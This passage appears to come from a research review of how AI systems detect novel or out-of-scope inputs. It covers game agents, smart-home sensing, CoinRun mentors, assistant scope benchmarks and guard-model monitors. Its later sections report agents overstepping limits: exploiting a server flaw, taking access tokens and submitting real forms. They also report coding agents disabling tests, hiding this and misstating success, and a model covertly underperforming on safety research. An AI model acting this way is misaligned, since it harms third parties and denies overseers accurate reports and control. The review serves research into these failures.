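*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested agents and people on Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. It combined eight changes to the game with five physical situations, such as rolling or falling objects, giving 40 combinations. The changes included pigs and blocks in a new colour, a fan that blew objects sideways, a slingshot on the opposite side of the screen and upside-down gravity. For each combination, an agent played 40 trials, each with up to 40 ordinary levels followed by 40 changed ones. Forty-seven people played shorter trials, with one to four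 ordinary levels and four changed ones, and reported after every level whether they had noticed anything new.

People correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, almost always on the first changed level. They solved about 74% of the changed levels on average, and 84% of the last two. Detecting the change was therefore easier for them than solving the changed levels, although a question after every level would have encouraged them to look for changes.

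The agents did far worse at both tasks. Three rule-based players and one that shot at random had to detect the change for themselves. Their detectors tracked how often the agent passed a level, without using the picture, and reported a change when that rate departed from its usual value. The most successful player, Datalab, was correct in about 45% of trials but solved less than 10% of the levels in the second half of the changed sequence. Under upside-down gravity, it was correct in 44% of trials and solved no levels. Pig Shooter, which fires straight at the pigs whatever the level looks like, was correct in only about 15% of trials because its results tended to stay the same when the game changed.

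Gamage and colleagues chose changes that stopped the old solution from working. They point out that this makes detection trivial in principle, since the agent only has to notice that its usual shot no longer works. Their experiments therefore favour detection, and they don't show how well agents would notice a change that left the old solution working.

The evaluators told seven learning agents when the change began, an advantage no real detector could give them. The two agents that adapted best still solved only about 44% of the levels in the second half of the changed sequence. When the slingshot was moved or gravity was reversed, they solved almost none, while people solved more than 90% of their last two levels. The agents aimed with a supplied trajectory planner that assumed the normal game, and they could not change how they aimed, so knowing that something had changed did not help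 them correct their shots.

Noticing the change helped human players more when the right action had changed more. In one combination, a stronger updraught required only a slight correction to a direct shot, and players who noticed it did not perform significantly differently from those who did not. In another, the updraught had become a downdraught and players had to roll an object under its influence. This required a much larger correction, and players who failed to notice did significantly worse. In five combinations, players who took longer to notice solved fewer of the final levels, with correlations between −0.6 and −0.7. Each combination had only about a dozen players, and most allowed no comparison because everyone noticed at once.

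### Smart homes

In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues applied SAIL-ON's approach to software that works out what a resident is doing, such as cooking or sleeping, from motion, door, light and temperature sensors. Each trial covered 200 days, with a change introduced on a random day between days 30 and 50. They ran 90 trials for each of eight kinds of change.

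The OTACON system learns a probability model of normal sensor data and computes the surprisal (−log p) of each new record, which is high for improbable records. It reports a change when surprisal shifts and remains at the new level. It also monitors the activity classifier's outputs and accuracy. After a detection, it retrains the classifier on recent data, using correct answers that the test environment supplies for about half of the classifications.

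The table lists the changes in order of how quickly OTACON detected them. Accuracy is shown as a percentage of a baseline classifier's accuracy before the change. It can exceed 100% partly because Holder and colleagues tuned OTACON's classifier more carefully than the baseline.

| Change | Trials correctly detected | Average days to detect, in those trials | Accuracy in the first 20 days | Accuracy over all days after the change |
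|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors in the home | 91% | 0.9 | 81% | 92% |
| Data from a different resident | 90% | 6.5 | 79% | 118% |
| Routine from a later date | 94% | 13.5 | 82% | 94% |
| Pretended departures from home | 87% | 18.7 | 91% | 111% |
| Cold that triggers motion sensors | 57% | 36.5 | 98% | 116% |
| Speeded-up daily activities | 22% | 48.2 | 103% | 106% |
| Sensors off in one room | 17% | 95.2 | 104% | 105% |
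| Extra sensors | 17% | 103.0 | 103% | 104% |

OTACON quickly detected the changes that did the most harm and usually failed to report the harmless ones. Holder and colleagues say the same pattern holds across difficulty levels within each kind of change, though they give no detection rates by difficulty to support this. In their example, three visitors are harder to adapt to than one but tend to be easier to detect, because accuracy falls further. Part of the pattern follows from OTACON's design, since it uses the classifier's accuracy as evidence of a change.

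The detector did not flag the extra sensors, but this was not a miss because it did not harm performance. The classifier had learned to work without those sensors and continued to do so.

By contrast, a detector that used only the sensor features raised an alarm in almost every trial, but in 78% of the trials with extra sensors the alarm came before the change. Ordinary days in these homes vary so much that a detector sensitive to any difference goes off early.

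Visitors were the clearest case of a change that was easier to detect than to handle. OTACON typically detected them within a day, but accuracy never fully recovered, because the classifier had to identify the resident's activity without any way to separate the resident's movements from a visitor's. After a switch to a different resident, retraining raised accuracy above its earlier level. The retraining required correct answers from outside, much as the learning algorithms with guarantees required a mentor.

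### The coin that moved

The Angry Birds detectors, and to some extent OTACON, detected a change by its effect on performance. A coffee robot that used this method would detect the vase only after breaking it. Experiments with a simpler video game tested whether an agent could ask for help before it made a mistake.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Di Langosco and colleagues gave the first explicit demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid monsters and other obstacles. The agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin, which is always at the far right during training. By the end of training, it collects the coin about 95% of the time. When researchers move the coin to a random place,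 the agent still clears every obstacle but ignores the coin and heads for the right-hand wall.

During training, the goals "get the coin" and "get to the wall" earned the same rewards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for goals that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same problem in a maze, where an agent that had always found its reward in the upper right corner kept going there after the reward had moved.

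In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave the CoinRun agent a mentor, a second agent trained with coins in random places. At each step, a detector determined whether the agent or the mentor chose the next action. They tested seven detectors on 1,000 levels each. Five measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action, for instance by checking whether its highest action probability fell below a threshold. The other two used Deep SVDD, a method that fits the smallest sphere around familiar examples and flags whatever lies far from its centre. One applied it to the game image and the other to the agent's internal features.

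The agent did better with any of the seven detectors than with no help. But requesting help equally often at random moments worked clearly better than using the five confidence measures, and about as well as using the two Deep SVDD detectors. The confidence measures triggered requests mostly at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so the mentor probably had more chances to steer the agent before it passed the coin.

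Trinh and colleagues tested whether better timing was possible by training two more help-seeking policies directly on levels with moved coins, which a developer could not do for an unforeseen change. Both policies did much better than the seven detectors and the random rule, and also beat the mentor playing alone. The policy that used the game image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent, so the image contained enough information to recognise the problem. But the coin takes up only a few pixels, and nothing in the original levels showed that its position mattered more than the background pattern.

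The policy that used the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many coins happened to lie. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. As with the classifier trained on cats and dogs, a detector could not use features that training had never rewarded.

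### Asking after a while

In a follow-up study by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut describes in his agenda, the mentor kept control for the rest of the level after the agent asked for help. The baseline this time was a random decision at the start of each level. Deep SVDD and an ensemble detector did no better than this baseline. The two best methods were a threshold on the agent's highest action probability and a rule that asked for help with a fixed probability q at every step, regardless of what was happening in the game.

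The rule works because the agent spends longer on levels that it fails to solve. The probability that it has asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)^t.

Suppose q, the chance that the agent asks for help at each step, is 0.2%. An agent that collects the coin after 100 steps has an 18% chance of having asked by then. One that stands at the wall until the game's limit of 1,000 steps has an 86% chance. The requests therefore concentrate on the levels where the agent needs help, even though the rule uses no information about coins. Plaut compares the rule to a person who has worked on a task for a while without solving it and decides to ask.

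Sophisticated detectors were at a disadvantage here because they were designed to flag unusual inputs, and a small yellow object in a new place is barely unusual. The rule indirectly measured a lack of success, which is also its main weakness. Plaut points out that waiting at the wall does no harm in CoinRun, so late help can still be useful. If reaching the wall killed the agent, most of the requests would come too late. He proposes a version of the game with that change, and describes the success of all the methods as moderate at best.

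The difficulty extends beyond CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over to an expert, across 19 environments that included grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method was consistently best, and the methods still fell substantially short of the best possible policies.

A developer in this position also has to choose among detectors and thresholds without any novel tasks to test them on. Danesh and colleagues partly solved this problem by training a deliberately weak agent on a small number of tasks, using the normal agent as its expert, and selecting the help-seeking policy that worked best for this pair on the full range of training tasks. The selection worked well, and they attribute the remaining gap to the simplicity of the policies. However, the procedure requires knowing how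 well the normal agent performs on the novel tasks, so that the weak agent can be trained to fail to a similar degree.

### Which task was easier

In CoinRun, improving the agent's behaviour directly was fairly simple. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin's position varied within the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained with the coin always on the right, then continued to learn in levels where the coin was elsewhere. It came to pursue the coin without any further reward information. A more general method, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), concentrates training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These can include rare levels where the intended goal and a substitute goal lead to different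 places.

This doesn't mean that acting well is easier in general than detecting novelty. Varying the coin's position is an obvious remedy only to a developer who already suspects that the position matters, and the same knowledge would have produced a good detector. With moved coins in the training data, Trinh and colleagues' image-based policy asked for help at the right times, and their mentor went to the right place. The original agent, trained without moved coins, did both badly because it lacked information about the change, which it needed for either task.

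The SAIL-ON scores don't give a simple ranking either, because detection rates and win rates measure different things. A 32% detection rate and an 81.6% win rate don't prove that Monopoly agents found detection harder. Comparisons between conditions are more informative. Detection was easier than coping when a change was either conspicuous or quickly harmful to the agent's results, and the agent's design also lacked something needed to cope with it, as with reversed gravity or visitors in the home. Coping was easier when the agent's method already took the changed quantity as an input, like a Monopoly rent, or didn't depend on it, like an extra sensor. In those cases an agent could perform well without ever reporting a change.

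These agents were hand-written formulas, rule-based players, conventional classifiers and small game-playing networks. They belong to an earlier generation of AI, so we can't use their scores to judge how well current systems detect novel situations or act in them. Newer systems may still show the same differences between detection and performance, but few researchers have looked. In February 2026, Plaut knew of no systematic study of goal misgeneralisation in language models. One obstacle is that developers rarely publish training data, which makes it hard to establish whether a situation is new to a model.

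*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) adds a small learned detector to an agent that operates a computer, and calls in more help when the agent seems to be stuck. On held-out recordings, the detector agreed with labels from the language model GPT-5.2 in 93.9% of cases, compared with 96.5% agreement between two runs of GPT-5.2. The paper attributes this to stuck agents repeating their reasoning and actions, which makes them easy to recognise from a short history. The recordings came from the same collection as the detector's training data, so the test did not measure how it handles novelty. Such a detector also would not help with an agent that deletes the wrong folder at the first attempt and moves on to the next task.

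## Whether language models recognise what lies outside their scope

Researchers have found two ways to test language models without knowing their full training data. They can give a model a written scope and test whether it keeps to it, or they can train their own safety monitor without examples of certain kinds of bad behaviour and test whether it catches that behaviour.

### A scope set out in writing

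A company that wants a narrow assistant usually starts with a general model and writes a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant in clinical research software that should answer only questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, even a correct answer could breach regulations or professional norms.

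The coffee robot had never come across a vase, but the assistant's underlying model has probably read a great deal about treatments and might answer well. The assistant has to decline because its developer told it to. It also has a written description of the boundary, which the robot never had. It only has to compare a request with its instructions, so recognising an out-of-scope request should be much easier than recognising novelty in general.

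Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well models make this comparison. They wrote system prompts for 21 roles, including assistants for banking, medical appointments and personnel questions. Each prompt set out what the assistant should answer, what it must decline and how to reply to a request outside its role. In English, each role received 50 in-scope questions and 3,351 out-of-scope ones, which came from a large collection of exam questions. In a harder test, Lei and colleagues reworded the out-of-scope questions to look in scope without changing the underlying request. The table gives the English results for seven models. A number followed by B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

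| Model | Accepts in-scope questions | Refuses plain out-of-scope questions | Refuses disguised out-of-scope questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

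Two openly downloadable models, Qwen-3 235B and Mistral 24B, refused almost every plain out-of-scope question. When out-of-scope questions looked in scope, Qwen answered about seven in ten and Mistral fewer than one in four. But Mistral also refused more than a quarter of the in-scope questions. Lei and colleagues combine acceptance and refusal into a single score out of 100, which is 77.8 for Qwen and 80.0 for Mistral, so a bank choosing between them would need the separate figures to see how they differ.

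The difference resembles a choice of threshold, since Qwen accepts doubtful requests and Mistral refuses them. The task doesn't force this trade-off. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 refused at least 95% of disguised questions while accepting nearly all in-scope ones. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the results are better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of how current assistants perform. Lei and colleagues also warn that a high score doesn't make an assistant safe. They got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer programming questions outside their roles by using a further transformation, whose details they withheld.

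Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most disguised questions but answered nearly all the plain ones, even though the plain ones had less to do with its role. It may have answered the plain exam questions because they were harmless and refused the disguised versions because the rewording made them look suspicious. If so, its refusals are poor evidence that it recognised what was outside its scope.

Some models could apparently recognise out-of-scope questions but didn't normally do so. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each user's question, telling the model to go back to its system prompt before responding. Llama-3.3 70B then refused 85.4% of disguised questions instead of 4.2%, while its acceptance of in-scope questions fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%. The added sentence contained no information about the scope, so Llama must already have had most of what it needed to tell the two kinds of question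 apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals of disguised questions rose from 37.3% to 93.8%, but its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 96.7% to 56.6%, so for that model the reminder worked more like a stricter threshold for accepting any question.

Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help either. Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without a reasoning step. With reasoning, five of the seven refused fewer plain out-of-scope questions, and the 14B version's refusal rate fell from 98.6% to 60.5%. The other two improved, and the 30B version's refusal rate on disguised questions rose from about 24% to 93%. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model more likely to justify accepting a request, but this doesn't explain why the other two improved.

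Models were also more likely to accept an out-of-scope question after accepting an earlier one. In the personnel role, Lei and colleagues first gave each model a disguised question that it was likely to accept, then asked another out-of-scope question in the same conversation. Llama-3.3 70B refused 53.0% of plain questions, down from 99.6%, and 2.8% of disguised ones, down from 68.9%. Mistral 24B still refused nearly all plain questions, but its refusals of disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. A developer who tests an assistant with single questions and assumes that its errors are independent would greatly underestimate how often it leaves its scope in a long conversation.

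The developer can also put a separate detector in front of the assistant. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a lightweight gate that is trained only on in-scope requests and rejects or reroutes the rest. The paper warns of both misses and false alarms, and adds that false alarms may be more common for some topics or groups of users. It recommends calibrating the threshold on representative in-scope traffic, which controls false alarms but, as with the pictures of clear kitchens, does not measure misses.

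### Failures that training left out

A written scope covers only what its author thought to include, and an assistant can also fail in ways that neither its instructions nor its safety training cover. Many developers therefore run a guard model alongside the assistant to read each conversation and estimate the probability that it is unsafe. But the guard model may also encounter kinds of failure that were absent from its own training data.

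To measure this weakness, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) created a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, that excluded seven known kinds of failure, and then tested the models on those seven. Existing guard models have already trained on vast collections of unsafe behaviour, so testing them would have required discovering several entirely new kinds of failure, and the next generation of models would probably train on those as well.

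An automated check of samples usually found the excluded behaviours in fewer than 1% of training conversations, and most of those matches were false positives. The guard models were built on general language models, whose earlier training data may well have included descriptions of such behaviours. The behaviours were new only relative to the training that taught the guard models what counts as unsafe. Feng and colleagues argue that real systems are in much the same position, because they learn most of their safety behaviour at that stage.

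In one kind of test conversation, the assistant calls a tool (an outside program such as a to-do list), the call fails, and the assistant tells the user that it succeeded. Tool calls in the training data had always succeeded and were safe, so a guard model may have learned that conversations with tool calls are safe. Feng and colleagues proposed adding a detector that could flag the error message as unfamiliar, even if the guard model had never been taught that the lie was wrong.

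They tried several detectors, including two that the four scoring methods described earlier would lead one to expect. One used perplexity, averaged over all the words of a conversation. The other used Mahalanobis distance, computed from the guard model's internal activity. They combined the scores as

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score,

and chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. No unfamiliar failures influenced the choice. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, and measured the share of unsafe ones that it caught. The results below are for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model.

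| Conversations | Guard model alone | With distance detector | With distance and perplexity detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar unsafe behaviour** | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| **Jailbreaks** (prompts that overcome a model's refusals) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| **Lying about missing or failed tools** | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| **Hiding the use of tools** | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| **Insecure code** | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
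| **Scheming** (harmful long-term plans, with signs that the model suspects a test) | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| **Extreme flattery** | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| **Trying to control the user** | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| **Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds** | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| **Average of all eight kinds** | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The guard model caught nine in ten unsafe conversations of a familiar kind but, on average, fewer than a third of unfamiliar ones. Adding both detectors took little effort and recovered about eight percentage points of that loss. In another model family, Qwen2.5, a 1.5B guard model with both detectors caught an average of 29.9% of unfamiliar failures, slightly more than the 28.5% caught by a 32B guard model alone. But even the best combination in the table missed more than half of the unfamiliar failures, including almost all of those that involved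 tools or insecure code.

Feng and colleagues trace the weak results to how each detector computes its score. Flattery puts improbable words throughout a reply, so average perplexity rises. A lie about a tool may take only a few words, which have little effect on the average over a whole conversation. In one test conversation, the user asked for a pizza and the assistant called a mortgage calculator, yet few of the words were improbable enough to stand out. The distance detector used a guard model's internal activity, where familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and some of the unfamiliar failures lay along it too. Feng and colleagues attribute this overlap to the network having discarded distinctions that its training never required, as the classifier trained on cats and dogs did.

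MOOD also contains 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the distance detector it flagged 98.4%. The detector correctly identified Swahili as new, but the language had no bearing on whether the conversations were safe. Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data. False alarms fell to 7.6%, while the average share caught across all eight kinds of unsafe conversation stayed at 44.8%.

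Correcting the detector took only twenty examples, which supports the idea that developers can deal with false alarms as they appear. But someone still has to notice the problem and confirm that the conversations are harmless, and the false-alarm rate after correction is more than seven times the 1% that the threshold allows for familiar conversations. The guard model's perfect result also needs some caution. All the Swahili conversations were safe, so a monitor that could not read Swahili and never flagged it would have done equally well.

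A developer could instead hope that a guard model trained on enough kinds of failure would learn to judge new ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding the excluded kinds to the training data. Some kinds resemble each other, such as the two that involve tools, so a model trained on six could catch the seventh because of a resemblance rather than the variety of its training. The researchers therefore trained a separate guard model on each additional kind, counted a failure as caught if any of the models for the other kinds flagged it, and compared the results with those of a single model trained on all six together. If variety itself improved the model's judgement, the single model should do better.

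With the smallest Gemma model, the single model caught 70.2% of scheming, while the separate models together caught 36.1%. The separate models caught slightly more jailbreaks (46.3% against 44.1%) and more flattery (49.7% against 42.7%). Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied training data alone. They monitor assistants because making the assistant itself behave well often looks much harder, and they cite years of work on jailbreaks in which separate classifiers proved the most promising defence. MOOD scores only the monitors, so it does not test whether monitoring an assistant is easier than making it behave well.

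### A refusal that is on by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, seems to have learned a fail-closed mechanism for questions of fact. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by replacing parts of the network with a simplified version whose units, called features, often correspond to ideas a person can name.

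Lindsey and colleagues tested a language model with a question about which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays. When the model was just continuing a text, it guessed pickleball. When it was answering a user as an assistant, it replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Other features that are active in any conversation with a user switch this group on, so the model's default is to decline, and an unfamiliar name strengthens that default. For a question about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies that he plays basketball.

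Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, its replies sometimes suggested uncertainty.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, the model said it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

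A fail-closed design is therefore only as reliable as the signal that lifts its restriction. The model's decision to answer should have depended on whether it could name one of Karpathy's papers, but it depended partly on whether the model recognised his name. The two usually go together, just as a machine that looks like ordinary equipment can usually be treated as ordinary equipment.

The evidence for the mechanism comes from a handful of prompts in one model. Lindsey and colleagues got clear effects only by changing the features much more than they vary in normal use, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan. They infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

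Researchers can also ask models directly which requests they would refuse. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four models 300 requests on sensitive topics, each in several wordings, and asked them to predict whether they would refuse. He then made each request in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its behaviour correctly in 95.7% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B in 80.0%.

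Models predicted their own refusals much less accurately for requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes accepted, depending on the wording. Sonnet 4.5 was right a little under 80% of the time on these requests, and GPT-5.2 about two thirds of the time. A developer could use the confidence a model states with each prediction to decide which doubtful cases to send to a person. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. This would work badly for GPT-5.2, which made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence. A model could also correctly predict that it would answer a request it ought to decline, so even a perfect score would show only that it can predict its refusals.

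### From recognising to stopping

A detector is useful only if the system acts on its warnings. In the Simplex architecture, control passes automatically to the simple controller when the monitor raises a flag. A language model that monitors itself has no such automatic switch, so it can recognise that it should stop but continue anyway.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested for this gap with harmful requests, which are outside the scope of almost every assistant. They made each request in finance, healthcare, education or law twice, once in ordinary chat and once when the model had tools for tasks such as placing trades or changing a student's grade. Fixed rules classed a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or left out a required approval. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe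 tool call when the model had tools.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure does not mean that it chose its actions well. Compared with neutral instructions, safety reminders in the system prompt narrowed the gap for all five models, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. These are fairly small open models with no planning or memory added, so larger commercial agents may behave differently. The matched prompts also differed in wording, because the versions with tools explicitly invoked them, and this may account for some of the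 gap.

Gupta and colleagues then examined whether the models failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and acted anyway. In each model's internal activity, they found a direction that separates harmful from harmless chat requests and is associated with refusal. When tools were available, activity along this direction was weaker in four of the five models, and in all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls. Recognition itself therefore seems to weaken somewhat when a model can act.

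That explains only part of the gap. When Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its level in chat, most of the models still made the majority of their unsafe calls. When an unsafe call did disappear, the model usually made no call at all rather than a safer one, which is acceptable for a fallback. But when the researchers strengthened the signal enough to eliminate nearly all unsafe calls, the models also stopped making harmless ones or produced worse output.

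In some recorded cases, an agent recognised the problem but acted badly anyway. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring, and in a similar share the agent severely misstated its success. In some sessions the agent reasoned that it shouldn't disable a test, then disabled it without telling the user. Better detection would not have helped in those sessions, because the agent had already reached the right conclusion.

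Anthropic described a related pattern in a report of 9 October 2026 on its own evaluations and internal use of Claude. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given. For example, after meeting an error in a university's public analysis tool, Claude Mythos Preview found a security flaw in the university's server and used it to complete the calculation. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a task in which Claude Mythos 5 had to identify the place in a photograph. It could not click on a government property map, so it took access tokens from the site and queried the map's server directly.

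In both cases, the agent had a clear sign that the task could not go ahead as planned. Detecting the problem required only reading an error message, but the agents treated the error as an obstacle to get past. Training may be part of the reason. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic said it was removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. An agent rewarded for getting past blocked tools learns to keep trying when it should use a fallback.

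Other cases in the report look more like failures of recognition. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of an online form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder while doing example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but the developer had not thought to prohibit submitting forms.

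Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal. The company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tools that detect and block such behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, the tools blocked every reported case, but those cases had prompted the company to build them. As with the image detectors that Lee and Kang tested, performance on known examples may overstate how well the tools will handle a new kind of workaround.

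The cases also don't show how often agents overstep, because nobody has published the number of tasks in which Claude met a restriction and stopped. A rate is available for a separate incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, and affected real people and organisations. The test conditions had removed much of what would normally have stopped it.

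A simple instruction can make language-model agents more likely to quit. In a 2025 study, Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, Plaut and two colleagues tested quitting as a fallback because the agents had no obvious mentor to ask. By default, the agents tended to act even when there was danger. The researchers then told the agents in the prompt that they could quit, and should if they could not rule out negative consequences. Average safety rose by 0.4 and average helpfulness fell by 0.03, both on scales from 0 to 3.

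The passage gave the agents no information about the particular dangers in their tasks, so, like Llama with its reminder, they must already have been able to recognise some risky situations but had not been acting on that ability. The wording also makes the agent fail-closed, since doubt is now a reason to stop. Helpfulness fell only slightly, which suggests that the agents did not simply quit every task. Still, a gain of 0.4 is only about an eighth of the scale, and an average doesn't show whether the worst actions became rarer.

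An agent that has doubts about a task may also carry on but do it poorly. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, discusses a finding that OpenAI published in November 2026. In a coding test with otherwise matched tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it presented the work as capabilities research. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence of a strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly.

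Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. The quitting prompt also asked for caution, but it explicitly allowed the agent to quit. Giving Astra a similar option might have turned some of its poor work into open refusals, which the researchers could have seen and questioned. In most of the sessions where they first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it as misaligned.

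## What happens when almost every input is new

Stopping at every new input is practical only if new inputs are rare. The coffee robot works in one kitchen, and its owner might tolerate an occasional halt. A chatbot or general-purpose agent works on whatever its users give it, and nearly all of that differs in some respect from everything in its training data.

### Why new inputs rarely lie between old ones

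The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. An input inside the hull of the training inputs is a weighted average of familiar cases. New inputs usually fall inside the hull if they have only one or two features, but almost never if they have many, because each feature is another chance to be extreme.

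Suppose a developer has 99 pictures of clear kitchens and describes each by a set of independent features. On any one feature, a new picture of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 98% chance of falling between the lowest and highest stored values. With 100 features, the chance that it falls within the range on every one is 0.98^100, or about 13%. With 1,000 features, the chance is about two in a billion. The picture is even less likely to fall inside the hull, which leaves out the corners of that range.

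Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly lies inside the convex hull of N earlier points if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and outside it if N is smaller. In 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. They also tested pictures from ImageNet, using the features of a trained network. With 10 of its 512 features, 90% of the test pictures lay inside the hull of a million training pictures. The share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

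The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so a perfect out-of-distribution detector would have flagged none of them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes that a system working with such data must go beyond its training examples even if the distribution never changes. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying outside the hull is a poor sign of trouble, since networks that classify pictures well are working almost entirely outside it.

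*Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test pictures fall outside the hull, but only to a "significant yet limited" extent. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer into the few dimensions that underlie it. Most test pictures then lay inside the hull, and better networks needed fewer dimensions. A picture whose pixels are new can therefore be familiar in everything the network uses to classify it.

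Text leaves just as much room for novelty. If a request has 20 words and the writer has only ten plausible choices for each word, there are 10^20 possible requests. A billion people each sending a hundred requests a day, with no repeats, would need about 2.7 million years to send them all. Real requests repeat much more than this, because many people type the same short questions. But a request that includes a page of the user's own code or a letter from their landlord has probably never occurred before.

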